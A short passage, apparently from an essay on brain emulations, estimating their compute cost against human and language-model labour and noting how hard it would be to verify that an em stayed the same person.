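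At current rental prices, those chips would cost about $40,000 an hour. Even if the em worked at five times human speed, it would cost $8,000 to do what a human does in an hour, compared with about $200 for a highly paid human. A language model can already write a 2,000-word memo for a few cents. If these figures are even roughly right, nobody would use early ems for ordinary work. People might still want them for purposes that require a particular person, such as outliving their bodies.

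Anyone who hoped to rely on such an em would need to know that it had stayed the same person. Watching an em live through ten years would take two years, even at five times human speed. The raw images from one brain would fill about a billion one-terabyte drives, so people would also have to trust the AI's account of what it had copied and what it had filled in before they could trust the em.
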